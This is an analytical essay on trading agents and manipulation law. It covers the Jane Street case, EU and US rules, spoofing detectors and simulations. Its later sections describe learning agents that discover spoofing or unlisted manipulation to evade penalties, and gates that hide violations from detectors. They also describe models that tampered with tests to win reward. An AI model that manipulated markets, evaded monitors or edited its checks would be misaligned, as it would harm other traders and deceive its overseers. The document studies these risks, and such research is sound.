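In December 2016, a court approved a settlement and found that Oystacher had entered and cancelled orders he never intended to fill, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016). He and his firm agreed to pay 2.5 million dollars and to have an independent monitor assess their trading for three years, as Reuters' *CFTC, Chicago trading firm reach $2.5 million 'spoofing' deal* (2016) reported. The monitor could have noticed a new strategy, but the announcements describe only the conduct that led to the settlement.

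### Jane Street's trading before and after a caution

An Indian case allows a more direct comparison because the regulator described trading before and after a dated warning. Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four of its companies of manipulating two share indices, the Bank Nifty and the Nifty. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order. SEBI issued this interim order before a hearing, based on a preliminary view of the evidence.

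The alleged schemes differ from spoofing because they rely on trades that execute. They exploit the difference in size between the options market and the share market. On 17 January 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the index's 12 bank shares, measured by the equivalent amount of shares. A firm could therefore lose money pushing the share prices and earn far more on its options.

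SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this in two ways. On 15 days it bought bank shares and futures early in the day, took a much larger opposite position in options while the index was high, and then sold what it had bought. On three other days it traded heavily near the close to move the index level that determined what expiring options would pay. SEBI calls this "extended marking the close". Over the 18 days the group earned 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2.0 billion on its intraday trades in the shares and futures.

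On 6 February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, acting on SEBI's instructions, sent two of the companies a caution letter advising them to avoid large options positions and the trading pattern it described. SEBI alleges that the group nevertheless marked the close on three days in May 2025, earning 3.7 billion rupees on options. This time it traded the Nifty, using futures but not shares. In SEBI's view, staying out of the share market gave the impression that the group was complying with the caution.

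The table compares the two days the order examines most closely for this pattern. Amounts are in billions of rupees. The 2024 trading figures cover the whole day, but the 2025 figures cover purchases in roughly the last two hours, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

| | 10 July 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Bank Nifty | Nifty |
| Alleged aim | A lower close | A higher close |
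| Trading in shares | 4.9 | None |
| Trading in futures on single shares | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| Trading in futures on the index | 7.4 | 25.1 |
| Options exposure at the close | −441.5 | +383.0 |

Options exposure is the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount as the options from a small change in the index. An exposure of 383 billion rupees would gain about 383 million if the index rose by 0.1 per cent. The group bought only about 74 billion rupees of futures that afternoon, so it would have made much more from a higher index on its options than on those futures.

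SEBI's comparison is weaker evidence of substitution than it first appears. The caution letter mentioned futures as well as shares, so futures trading was part of the prohibited pattern. If SEBI's account is correct, the group dropped one part of that pattern and continued with the rest. Shares had also made up only about 8 per cent of the group's trading in shares and futures on 10 July 2024. Those share trades could still have mattered, because the exchange calculates the index from share prices, and futures affect it only indirectly.

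The early-day buying can't have ended because of the letter, since SEBI's last alleged instance was on 3 July 2024, seven months earlier. SEBI had contacted Jane Street about its trades in August 2024 and announced measures against excessive options trading that October, so either could have changed the group's conduct before the letter did. The order also covers only a selection of very profitable Bank Nifty days from the earlier period, so the early-day buying may have continued on days that SEBI hadn't yet examined.

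The order also describes a possible way around a rule that bars foreign investors in India from buying and selling the same shares within a day. Jane Street's Indian company, which wasn't subject to the rule, made such trades while two of the group's foreign companies held large positions in futures and options. SEBI says this arrangement appears to have let the group carry out the scheme without specifically breaking the rule. The conduct does fall outside the rule's wording, but a foreign firm may have ordinary reasons to open a local company, and the order doesn't show that the group had used a different strategy until the rule blocked it.

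### Jane Street's answer and the position in 2026

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. In July 2025 it told employees that its trading was "basic index arbitrage", Tiwari and Modak report in *Jane Street calls Sebi order 'fundamentally mistaken' over allegations*. Index arbitrage means profiting from a difference between the price of the shares in an index and the price of futures or options on that index, by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. The firm also said that SEBI had repeatedly rebuffed its attempts to discuss the matter since February.

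Arbitrage fits the alleged early-day trades in one respect, since the group bought shares and took the opposite position in options. But the two sides of a simple arbitrage should roughly balance, and SEBI says the options positions were much larger. On 15 May, the futures purchases and the options both gained from a rising index, whereas in a simple arbitrage one would offset the other. There could still be an ordinary explanation, because a trader who had sold futures to offset the risk of an options position might need to buy them back as the options expired. Judging whether that happened would require knowing the group's other positions and the timing of its trades.

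SEBI also measured how far the group's trades were above or below the previous trade price. On 15 May the total was positive in 48 of the 50 single-stock futures, which suggests that the group's buying pushed prices up. An honest buyer in a hurry would often produce the same result, so this is evidence of pressure on prices but not of motive. Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* reports that Jane Street's lawyers argued at a hearing in October 2026 that bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its positions.

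The firm also relies on two official reviews from late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* says both reportedly found no proof that its trades had influenced the index to benefit its options. The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* reports the firm's claim that the reviews found no such evidence in 48 of 53 trading periods.

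That is a serious answer to some of SEBI's allegations, but it leaves five periods unexplained. The reviews covered trading only up to April 2024, so they can't be used to defend the trades that followed the caution. Nine of the 21 days in SEBI's order came after the reviews ended, including all three in May 2025.

SEBI barred the four companies from trading and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees. It lifted the ban later in July 2025, after they paid the money into an escrow account. That September the Securities Appellate Tribunal paused SEBI's hearings with Jane Street and asked SEBI to explain why it was withholding documents, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*.

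*Jane Street appeal* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the tribunal had reserved its decision on the documents as of 21 October 2026. SEBI said the case was still at the investigative stage. Earlier that month, its lawyer had told the tribunal that SEBI would probably withdraw the interim order if Jane Street could show that it hadn't manipulated the market. The alleged change after the caution therefore remains unproven.

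### What a sharp threshold could reveal

None of these cases shows that a rule or warning caused traders to switch from spoofing to another named strategy. A rule with an exact time limit provides a different kind of evidence, because researchers can count orders on either side of the limit without deciding what each trader intended.

In 2013, Italy began taxing high-frequency traders on orders they changed or cancelled within half a second. The tax applied only when these orders exceeded a set share of a trader's orders in a day. If traders responded by keeping orders slightly longer, cancellations should have clustered just after half a second.

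Suppose that before a tax like this, traders cancelled 10,000 orders a day within half a second of placing them, and another 1,000 in the next twentieth of a second. After the tax, they cancelled 7,000 and 2,200. At most 1,200 of the 3,000 missing early cancellations moved to just past the limit. Traders may have kept the other 1,800 orders for longer, or never sent them. These figures are invented to explain the test and aren't estimates for Italy.

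Even a clear cluster would show only that traders avoided the tax, because honest market makers also cancel many orders quickly and would have the same reason to wait a few milliseconds. To connect the cluster with manipulation, a researcher would have to look at what the same traders did while their orders were open.

Finding no cluster wouldn't rule out substitution either, because a false order can mislead other traders for much longer than half a second. Nandi and colleagues' spoofing pattern allows up to 180 seconds between entry and cancellation, so many spoofers might never have owed such a tax.

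Some currency trading platforms have used a stricter rule, a minimum order lifetime, during which a trader can't cancel. Unlike the tax, which resembles a penalty in the reward, this rule resembles a hard constraint. It makes a brief false order riskier, because someone may fill the order before the trader can cancel it.

It also makes honest orders riskier, because a market maker can't withdraw an outdated offer before a faster trader takes it. In the earlier example of quote stuffing, such a trade cost the market maker six dollars on 300 shares. If this happens to one in every 100 such offers, the average cost is six cents an offer, or 0.02 cents a share. The market maker will probably widen its spread to recover the money. But buyers and sellers may gain from displayed depth they can rely on. The rule could therefore make a market better or worse, depending on how often each of these happens.

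To estimate the effect on market quality, a researcher would compare changes in spreads, depth and volatility after the rule with changes in a similar market that had no such rule. This would be difficult in Italy because the country introduced a tax on share purchases in the same year, and either tax could have reduced trading or widened spreads.

### Before and after a ban

A broad ban or a major prosecution has no exact threshold, so a researcher has to compare conduct over time, which can mislead. Gao and Mizrach's data are poor evidence that spoofers switched to quote stuffing after the US ban of 2010, even though quote stuffing peaked the following year. The ban is part of the law on futures trading, while the data cover shares and funds. Quote stuffing also declined later while the ban remained in force, which counts against a switch.

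Counting prosecutions would be even less reliable, because better surveillance can reveal more of the misconduct. Suppose traders spoof 1,000 times a year and a regulator detects 10 per cent of the episodes. After a ban they spoof 400 times, but improved software detects half. Known cases double from 100 to 200, even though spoofing has fallen by more than half. If the software detects a second strategy for the first time that year, that strategy will also seem to have become more common.

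Market conditions also change, and a volatile year may make momentum ignition more profitable whether or not anyone enforces the ban on spoofing. Some spoofers stop, and new traders arrive with other strategies. In market-wide data, this turnover can look as if the same traders had changed their conduct.

A better study would follow individual accounts and compare former spoofers with similar traders who had never spoofed. Let A₀ and A₁ be the former spoofers' average use of another strategy before and after enforcement, and C₀ and C₁ the same averages for the comparison group. The estimated shift is

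(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

If former spoofers go from four episodes of momentum ignition a month to ten, while the comparison group goes from four to eight, the estimated effect of enforcement is two extra episodes a month. The other four probably reflect something that affected everyone. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without enforcement, which is doubtful if spoofers take up profitable new strategies faster than other traders. Several years of data from before the ban would help check this assumption.

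The study would also need a consistent definition of spoofing and a way to recognize the second strategy that didn't depend on which cases regulators chose to pursue. Regulators have suitable records, such as the futures data Clark-Joseph used, but that data covers only a few weeks in 2010. Comparable records from later years could show whether the accounts that stopped spoofing started doing something else.

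## Does a general ban on manipulation catch what a list leaves out?

Lawmakers have the same problem as the developer. If they prohibit only named patterns, traders can look for others. European and American law therefore combine lists of examples with broader prohibitions, which a regulator or court can apply to conduct that nobody had described beforehand.

### The European rules

The main European text is the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Article 15 prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation, and Article 12 defines manipulation largely by its effect. An order, trade or any other behavior qualifies if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it holds a price at an artificial level. Another clause covers conduct that affects the price through any "form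 of deception or contrivance".

The clause on misleading signals doesn't mention intent, while the clause on spreading false information applies only to someone who knew or should have known that the information was false.

A trader accused of giving misleading signals can escape liability by showing that the conduct had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. National regulators decide which practices to accept, based on factors such as transparency and the effect on liquidity. A legitimate reason alone is therefore not a defense, although the trader can still argue that the signal wasn't misleading.

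One example in Article 12 is placing or cancelling orders, including by algorithm, when this has one of these effects by delaying the exchange's systems, making genuine orders harder to identify, or creating a misleading signal, for instance by starting a trend. This wording covers much of quote stuffing and momentum ignition without naming either.

The names appear in Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), which spells out the regulation's indicators of manipulation.

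| Strategy | Name in Annex II | Conduct described |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Layering and spoofing | Multiple or large orders on one side of the book, removed after a trade on the other |
| Quote stuffing | Quote stuffing | Large numbers of orders, cancellations or updates that confuse or slow other traders, or hide the trader's own strategy |
| Order fading | None | – |
| Momentum ignition | Momentum ignition | Orders or trades likely to start a trend, so that the trader can open or close a position at a good price |
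| Hidden-liquidity probing | Ping orders, phishing | Small orders that reveal hidden ones, or trades that uncover other traders' orders, followed by an order that exploits the information |

Order fading is the only one of the four alternatives to spoofing without its own entry in the annex. The annex lists "smoking", in which a trader posts attractive orders to draw in slower traders and then quickly changes them to less generous terms. It also lists orders withdrawn before execution that give a misleading impression of supply or demand. That entry would probably cover a trader who displays 900 shares and never means to sell them all. It might also cover an honest market maker who offers the same 300 shares on three exchanges, because the description depends on the impression the orders give. But the entry's title refers to orders placed "with no intention of executing them", which doesn't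 fit the honest market maker.

The two entries for probing bear on the earlier question of whether a small exploratory order is wrong in itself or only because of what the trader does next. The entry for phishing includes the next trade, but the entry for ping orders doesn't, so a small order alone can count as a sign of manipulation. But the European Union says that its indicators are not exhaustive and don't necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

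Annex II also covers several forms of manipulation that the penalties discussed so far miss. It lists the pump and dump, as well as manipulation across exchanges and across related products, which would include the false order in a second market from the worked example. A developer who turned the whole annex into penalties would penalize much more than Nandi and colleagues' spoofing pattern, but many entries depend on the trader's purpose, which order data doesn't record.

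### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the European Commission revised the annex through its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026), giving algorithmic trading as one reason. Regulators may now assess the indicators over periods shorter or longer than a day. Suppose an algorithm accounts for 40,000 of the 50,000 shares traded in one minute, and four million are traded that day. Those trades make up 80 per cent of the minute's volume but only 1 per cent of the day's, so a daily measure would hide the algorithm's influence.

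Under the new wording in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../* (2026), a price change that reverses only in part can count as a reversal. Regulators may also consider traders who hold no large position but would benefit from a price change, for example by avoiding a demand for more collateral. The revision added no new named practices, so order fading is still not listed.

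The changes took effect on 5 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). The European Securities and Markets Authority had given the Commission technical advice on them about 18 months earlier, in February 2025. A learning agent can find a new strategy much faster than that. In the meantime, regulators have to rely on the general clauses.

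### The American rules

The US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid ...". It also prohibits conduct "of the character of" spoofing.

The CFTC explained how it reads this ban in the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Carelessness isn't enough for a violation, and neither is recklessness. A single instance can be enough if the trader had the prohibited intent. The guidance gives four examples of spoofing and makes clear that there may be others:

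- submitting or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system;
- submitting or cancelling orders to delay another person's trades;
- submitting or cancelling several orders to create an appearance of false depth;
- submitting or cancelling orders to create artificial price movements.

The CFTC's 2011 proposal contained only the first three examples. Together, the examples go well beyond what is usually called spoofing, since overloading a quotation system is a form of quote stuffing. But the CFTC reads the ban as requiring an intent to cancel in every case, so the examples offer little help against momentum ignition through trades that execute.

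Several of the trading firms and exchanges that commented on the proposal wanted a narrower ban. Some asked the CFTC to require an intent to mislead, because honest trading could otherwise look exactly like the prohibited conduct. Another asked it to exempt any order that someone could have filled. The CFTC refused to add a requirement that Congress had left out or to treat a partial fill as proof of honesty. But it accepted that cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing.

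Congress also let the CFTC make rules against "any other trading practice that is disruptive of fair and equitable trading", so the regulator can prohibit a new pattern without waiting for Congress. In 2013 the CFTC issued only guidance under the new law and kept the option of making rules later. Such a rule would extend the list, but only after someone had noticed the pattern.

The broader protection comes from the Act's general provisions on manipulation. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which introduced the spoofing ban, also added a fraud provision. The CFTC adopted a rule under that provision in 2011, and recklessness is enough to violate the rule. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein describe the CFTC's new powers as vast in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*. An older prohibition on price manipulation is harder to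 enforce because the CFTC has to prove that the trader could influence the price, intended to make it artificial, and succeeded.

Exchanges also have their own rules. The law firm Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) summarizes some of them. Rule 575 of CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-mini futures trade, prohibits orders that a trader intends to cancel. It also prohibits orders meant to mislead other traders, whether or not the trader plans to cancel them, and messages sent with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading.

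American law on share trading is less settled. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and colleagues, 2018) reports that federal courts disagree about whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. A trader accused of momentum ignition would have good reason to raise this, because the trades in that strategy are real.

### An order that the trader is willing to fill

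García Arenas's market maker is a useful test of these rules. Suppose a trader in a futures market wants to sell one contract and, like that market maker, first places a large bid to speed up the sale. The trader doesn't plan to cancel the bid and is content for someone to fill it. The price doesn't move.

This pattern falls outside the European entry for layering and spoofing, which refers to orders "with no intention to be executed". It isn't momentum ignition either, because it involves no trend. A regulator might try to use the entry for "painting the tape", which covers orders displayed to give an impression of activity, but would probably have to rely on the general clause.

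| Rule | Who brings the case | What they must show | Does the pattern fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, misleading signals | A national regulator | An actual or likely misleading signal | Probably, if the regulator can show that the apparent demand was misleading |
| American spoofing ban | The CFTC | Intent to cancel before execution | No |
| American fraud rule | The CFTC | Intentional or reckless deception | Possibly |
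| CME Rule 575 | The exchange | Intent to mislead other traders | Yes, if the exchange can prove the intent |

The trader's best defense in Europe is that the bid was real, since anyone could have sold to it. The regulator could answer that the trader wanted to sell and bid only to make the sale easier. A long trading record would help decide between these accounts. If the trader placed large bids mainly when it had contracts to sell, the bids were probably meant to help it sell. Intent therefore matters even under a clause that doesn't mention it, because whether the signal was misleading may depend on what the trader wanted.

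Finding the pattern could take a long time. European exchanges and brokers must report suspected manipulation without delay, but an order that someone fills attracts less suspicion than one the trader cancels. Resolving a case takes even longer. Five years passed between the first alleged spoofing and the settlement in the American case against Igor Oystacher, and more than 11 between the start of the alleged layering and the decision on appeal in the Avalon case. Both cases involved familiar forms of manipulation. If the pattern were new, the parties would also argue about whether the law covers it.

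### Whose intent counts when an algorithm learns to manipulate?

Courts often infer a trader's intent from messages, testimony and repeated conduct. They may have much less evidence of intent if a learning algorithm chose the orders. Byrd's unconstrained agent, for example, learned to spoof by itself, so if a firm had used it in a real market, perhaps nobody there would have intended to cancel any particular order. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman discuss the problem of intent in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, a 2021 draft.

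One response is to look for something like intent in the algorithm itself. A developer could return a simulated market to the moment when the agent placed an order, run it forward a thousand times, and check what the agent does when someone is about to fill the order. A spoofing agent should tend to withdraw it, while an honest one should usually leave it there unless the price is out of date. Just counting how often the agent cancels would be less informative, because an honest market maker also cancels nearly every order. Even the better test wouldn't catch a manipulator who is willing to have the order filled, and a court might not accept the result as proof of intent.

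The better response is to judge the people who built or used the algorithm. A firm that sees its algorithm spoof in testing and uses it anyway knows what it is likely to do. A firm that ignores obvious warnings may be reckless. Recklessness is enough under the American fraud rule, but not under the spoofing ban as the CFTC reads it. Registered futures firms must also supervise their trading diligently, and a regulator can enforce that duty without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. In Europe, the clause on misleading signals doesn't require intent, and Article 12 also covers people who took part in the firm's decision to carry out the activity, in accordance with national law.

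This answers much of the argument that manipulation law fails once no human chooses the orders. It works less well when the firm has taken reasonable precautions. A firm could cite low detector scores, like those of Byrd's guided agents, as evidence of care. But those agents also earned far more than the honest policy, and a regulator could reply that a careful firm would have looked into the source of the extra profit. Whether a court found the firm reckless might depend on whether anyone there had compared the agents' profits with those of the honest policy.

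*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues, more pessimistically, that the European liability rules can fail to deter manipulation by AI, leaving the rest of the market to bear the harm. One reason is that manipulation is hard to detect across Europe's fragmented markets. Moving liability from the algorithm to the firm doesn't solve this, because a regulator still has to find the manipulation before it can ask what the firm knew.

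### Why a general clause is hard to use in training

A general clause can cover new conduct because someone interprets it after the event. A court deals with relatively few cases, can examine the whole record of each one, and hears both sides. A trader who thinks of a new scheme can also anticipate that a court would consider it misleading, and can decide against it even if no list mentions it.

A learning agent responds to its reward, so the judgment has to enter that reward as a number. An agent that acts once a second makes 23,400 decisions in a trading day of six and a half hours. Training it over 10,000 simulated days produces 234 million decisions, and the penalty formula needs a value of m for each of them.

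The developer could score each day as a whole when it ends, since reinforcement learning can use delayed rewards. The number of judgments is harder to reduce. If an expert took one hour to review each simulated day, reviewing 10,000 days would take about five years of full-time work. The expert would also have to start again whenever the developer changed the market or the agent.

The developer therefore has to replace the clause with an estimate of how someone would apply it. Let c be 1 if a court would eventually call a strategy manipulative and 0 if it wouldn't, and let e be the estimate, between 0 and 1. The developer would like to train the agent on

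gain − λc

but can only use

gain − λe.

Suppose λ is 500 dollars and, for simplicity, e is 0 for honest trading. Ordinary spoofing gains 180 dollars more than honest trading, and its e is 0.95. An unfamiliar strategy gains 60 dollars more, and its e is only 0.05, even though a court would condemn it too.

| Strategy | Gain | Score with the court's judgment | Score with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
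| Honest trading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary spoofing | 180 | −320 | −295 |
| Unfamiliar manipulation | 60 | −440 | 35 |

The agent would trade honestly if training used the court's judgment, but with the estimate it chooses the unfamiliar manipulation. The estimate misjudges the manipulation that the list left out, and training favors any strategy for which such an error is large enough to leave a profit. Even an estimate that is right about almost all ordinary trading may therefore be wrong about the strategy the agent learns.

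In this example, any λ above 1,200 dollars would make the unfamiliar strategy unprofitable. In practice, though, a larger λ would also penalize honest trades that the estimate misclassifies as manipulation, and the agent might respond by hardly trading at all.

A developer can use the general clause almost as a court does at only one stage, after training. Experts could review a sample of the finished agent's trading and refuse to release the agent if they find that it misled anyone. The agent hasn't learned to satisfy these reviewers, so their judgment is harder to evade than the penalty. But they lose some of this advantage if the developer keeps retraining the agent until a version passes, because they may have missed that version's manipulation.

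## Can a detector trained on examples recognize patterns nobody listed?

A list of prohibited patterns grows only when someone notices a new form of manipulation. To avoid this kind of delay, Armstrong proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI system treat patches as examples and learn what they have in common, rather than treat each one as a separate rule. A detector trained on known cases of manipulation applies much the same idea to trading.

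### Learning from patches

Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They then have to forbid breaking blue vases, red vases, black vases and so on. A robot that treated these prohibitions as examples might conclude that it shouldn't break any vase. Armstrong notes that even the first prohibition takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

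He hoped the idea would extend much further, so that a system given patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" might work out for itself that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples is rich enough for this, and whether the system might just learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

For the proposal to work, the examples have to vary in everything except the feature that matters. If every broken vase were white, the robot couldn't tell whether color mattered. The system must also be able to observe what the examples share, and it has to learn the rule its designers want out of the many that fit. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that neural networks tend toward the simplest rule that fits, and that a rule against breaking vases is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that this helps only when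 the simplest rule is the intended one.

A detector trained on examples of one kind of manipulation may not recognize another. Byrd's detector recognized spoofing almost perfectly from the sequence of orders and cancellations on each side of the book. That pattern fitted his examples, but it doesn't describe momentum ignition, in which the orders execute. In both strategies the trader provokes a price move and profits from it, but one account's orders don't show how other traders reacted. A detector might do better with data on the whole market and examples of several kinds of manipulation. It would also need many examples of honest trading that looks similar, or it may learn to treat heavy cancellation itself as manipulative.

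### What zero alerts can mean

A developer might judge an agent by how few alerts it causes. To test what that count measures, Nandi and colleagues let two of Anthropic's language models trade in their TradeGauntlet simulator. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240, each 12 minutes long. The models had lawful tasks, either to buy 40 lots (units of quantity) cheaply or to make a market.

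The buying task produced no alerts. In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own waiting orders. Without a gate or any warning, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. With a gate, the number fell to zero, but Sonnet still submitted 16 orders that would have self-matched, which the gate rejected. Because the gate blocks self-matches, the detector would find none whether or not the model had improved.

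The same can happen with a limit on size. One of Nandi and colleagues' patterns requires a group of waiting orders totaling at least three times the usual depth. Their stricter gate rejects any order that would take the account's total on one side above twice that depth. In the invented book, where the usual depth is 300 shares, the alert requires at least 900 shares but the gate allows at most 600, so the alert can't occur, regardless of how well the detector works. Nandi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the gate's multiple is smaller than the detector's, even if the depth changes while the orders are waiting.

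The stricter gate also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the quantity it both bought and sold, by about 15 per cent. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a limit on the number of price levels and only 9 broke the cap on total size.

A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced the number of sessions in which Sonnet matched its own orders from 10 in 30 to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku seldom matched its own orders even without the reminder, which reduced its fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. Similarly, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), telling models which exploits to avoid reduced cheating in all but one model but didn't eliminate it.

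### What caps on displayed size remove

A cap on how much a trader can display can limit how much they mislead others, without recognizing any pattern. To measure this, Nandi and colleagues ran each strategy in a market where displayed orders move the price and again in one where they don't. The difference in the trader's final wealth is the gain from the price response.

A cap at twice the usual depth reduced the highest gain that computer searches found by about 37 to 44 per cent, and a cap at the usual depth by about 59 to 67 per cent. These figures are rough because they compare the best results of different searches. When only orders near the best price could move the market, the looser cap reduced the gain by 0 to 24 per cent, depending on the assumed price response, and the stricter cap reduced it by about half.

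A gain of this kind isn't necessarily a profit. The strategies lost money overall because they paid the spread on their trades, and the price response only reduced the loss. This may not hold under the stricter cap, for which the totals aren't given. Nandi and colleagues also warn that displayed orders could earn more than their figures show.

The next table shows what the caps cost lawful traders, all of them simple programs, when the price response matched data for Microsoft shares.

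| Lawful trader | Cap at twice the usual depth | Cap at the usual depth |
|---|---|---|
| Trader filling a large order on a schedule | No real change | Fills 20 percentage points less of the order |
| Trader filling a large order in slices of 10 lots | No real change | Fills 8 percentage points less of the order |
| Small market maker | No real change | No real change |
| Large market maker | Trades slightly more | Hardly trades |
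| Patient market maker | Trades 31 per cent less, with no detectable change in profit | Hardly trades |

The looser cap therefore costs most of these traders little but leaves more than half of the gain in place. The stricter cap removes more of the gain but drives out the larger market makers.

The patient market maker, which leaves its quotes in the book for several minutes, gained more from the price response than any strategy the searches found. A developer who penalized all profit from the price response, rather than particular patterns, would penalize this lawful trader most.

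### Tests on unfamiliar manipulation

Nandi and colleagues' fixed rules raised no alerts on strategies that a search had tuned to those rules. A trained detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions of these strategies, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a lawful large market maker. The detector had learned from random members of the same family of strategies, so it was recognizing new variations of a familiar kind of manipulation. Nandi and colleagues say the perfect score isn't evidence that the detector can recognize manipulation in general.

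Kularatnam and Stathaki made the test slightly harder by using one rule to label the order-book data for training and a somewhat different rule to label the data for testing. Their model was right 91 per cent of the time when it only had to tell buy-side from sell-side spoofing. The task that matters in surveillance is separating spoofing from everything else, and the model did that much less well. When the data also included sequences that were neither kind of spoofing, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent, but the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 80 to 46 out of 100.

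Some forms of spoofing are harder to detect than others. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for three stocks. The models they compared detected false orders spread over several price levels less well than false orders at the best price alone.

A direct test of generalization would leave a whole type of manipulation out of training. A researcher could train one detector on spoofing, quote stuffing and momentum ignition, train another on those three plus probing for hidden orders, and compare how much probing each finds at the same rate of false alerts. None of the experiments above does this. Lin and Yang leave other types of manipulation to future work, and note that models trained only on labelled cases generally have to be retrained for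 each new type. Zhao, in *Machine learning approaches for market manipulation detection in surveillance systems*, had access to cases documented by the French financial regulator, but concentrated on layering. Labelled cases are scarce, so it is hard to collect enough of several types.

Another approach avoids this shortage by learning what ordinary trading looks like and flagging departures from it. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs rare patterns badly, so the size of the error can indicate how unusual a sequence is. In *Stock Price Manipulation Detection Using Deep Unsupervised Learning*, Leangarun (2021) applied unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled cases, to Thai stocks, arguing that scanning for fixed patterns works less well as manipulators adapt.

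A detector trained on examples could in principle recognize a pattern nobody listed, if the pattern is unusual. It might miss order fading, because honest market makers also withdraw duplicate offers after a trade. A manipulative strategy that was common in the training data would look ordinary too. On the other hand, a burst of honest trading after unexpected news might look very unusual. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (2023), which uses data from the Montréal derivatives exchange, warns that a high anomaly score alone is not evidence of a crime.

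A detector can still be useful if it misses some manipulation. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) found that their detector missed nearly all disguised spoofing until they retrained it, but the disguise removed most of the effect on prices. By the second round, the spoofer earned 310, compared with 324 for the same trading without false orders. The difference was not statistically significant, but spoofing no longer brought extra profit. A detector that manipulators can evade can therefore still close the gaps in a list of known patterns, as long as evading it removes the extra profit. Wang and Wellman caution that their results depend on the simulation, and that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the effect on prices.

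### How many alerts are correct?

Manipulation is probably rare compared with honest trading, so even with a low false-alert rate, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is manipulative and that a detector catches every such session but also flags 3 per cent of lawful ones. Nandi and colleagues' trained detector had this false-alert rate in testing, where it flagged 15 out of 500 lawful sessions. In 1,000 sessions, the detector would produce one correct alert and about 30 false ones, so only about one alert in 31 would be correct.

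In general, if π is the share of sessions that are manipulative, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of lawful sessions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For half of the alerts to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that f is that low would take about 3,000 independent lawful sessions without a false alert, six times as many as Nandi and colleagues tested.

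The average also hides large differences between traders. All 15 false alerts came from the large market maker, which the detector flagged in 15 per cent of its sessions. If the detector flagged all lawful sessions at that rate, only one alert in 151 would be correct. Fixed rules can be just as uneven. Nandi and colleagues' rules flagged none of the 500 lawful sessions, but in another test they flagged 34 of 40 sessions of a lawful market maker that renewed its quotes every three minutes.

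Lin and Yang report a much better ratio. Their best model found 95 per cent of the inserted spoofing, and about 40 per cent of its alerts were correct. But the second figure depends on how much spoofing they inserted, so the same model would produce a larger proportion of false alerts in a real market if manipulation were rarer there.

An investigator can dismiss a false alert, but a penalty in training takes effect immediately. With the 500-dollar penalty from the earlier worked example, a detector that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest sessions would reduce the score for honest trading by an average of 15 dollars a session. Before any penalty, the small false order scored only 5 dollars less than honest trading, so if the detector never flagged that order, it would now score 10 dollars more. False alerts can thus make manipulation worthwhile for an agent even where honest trading would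 otherwise score higher.

### Does training against one exploit reduce others?

Research on language models offers some evidence about whether penalties generalize. Developers train many of these models with reinforcement learning, and some models learn to get the reward by cheating on their tasks.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles to solve in code and let them edit the test that checked the answer. They penalized a model whenever it passed the test without solving the puzzle. In this environment, that always involved tampering with a file, so the penalty covered every available form of cheating.

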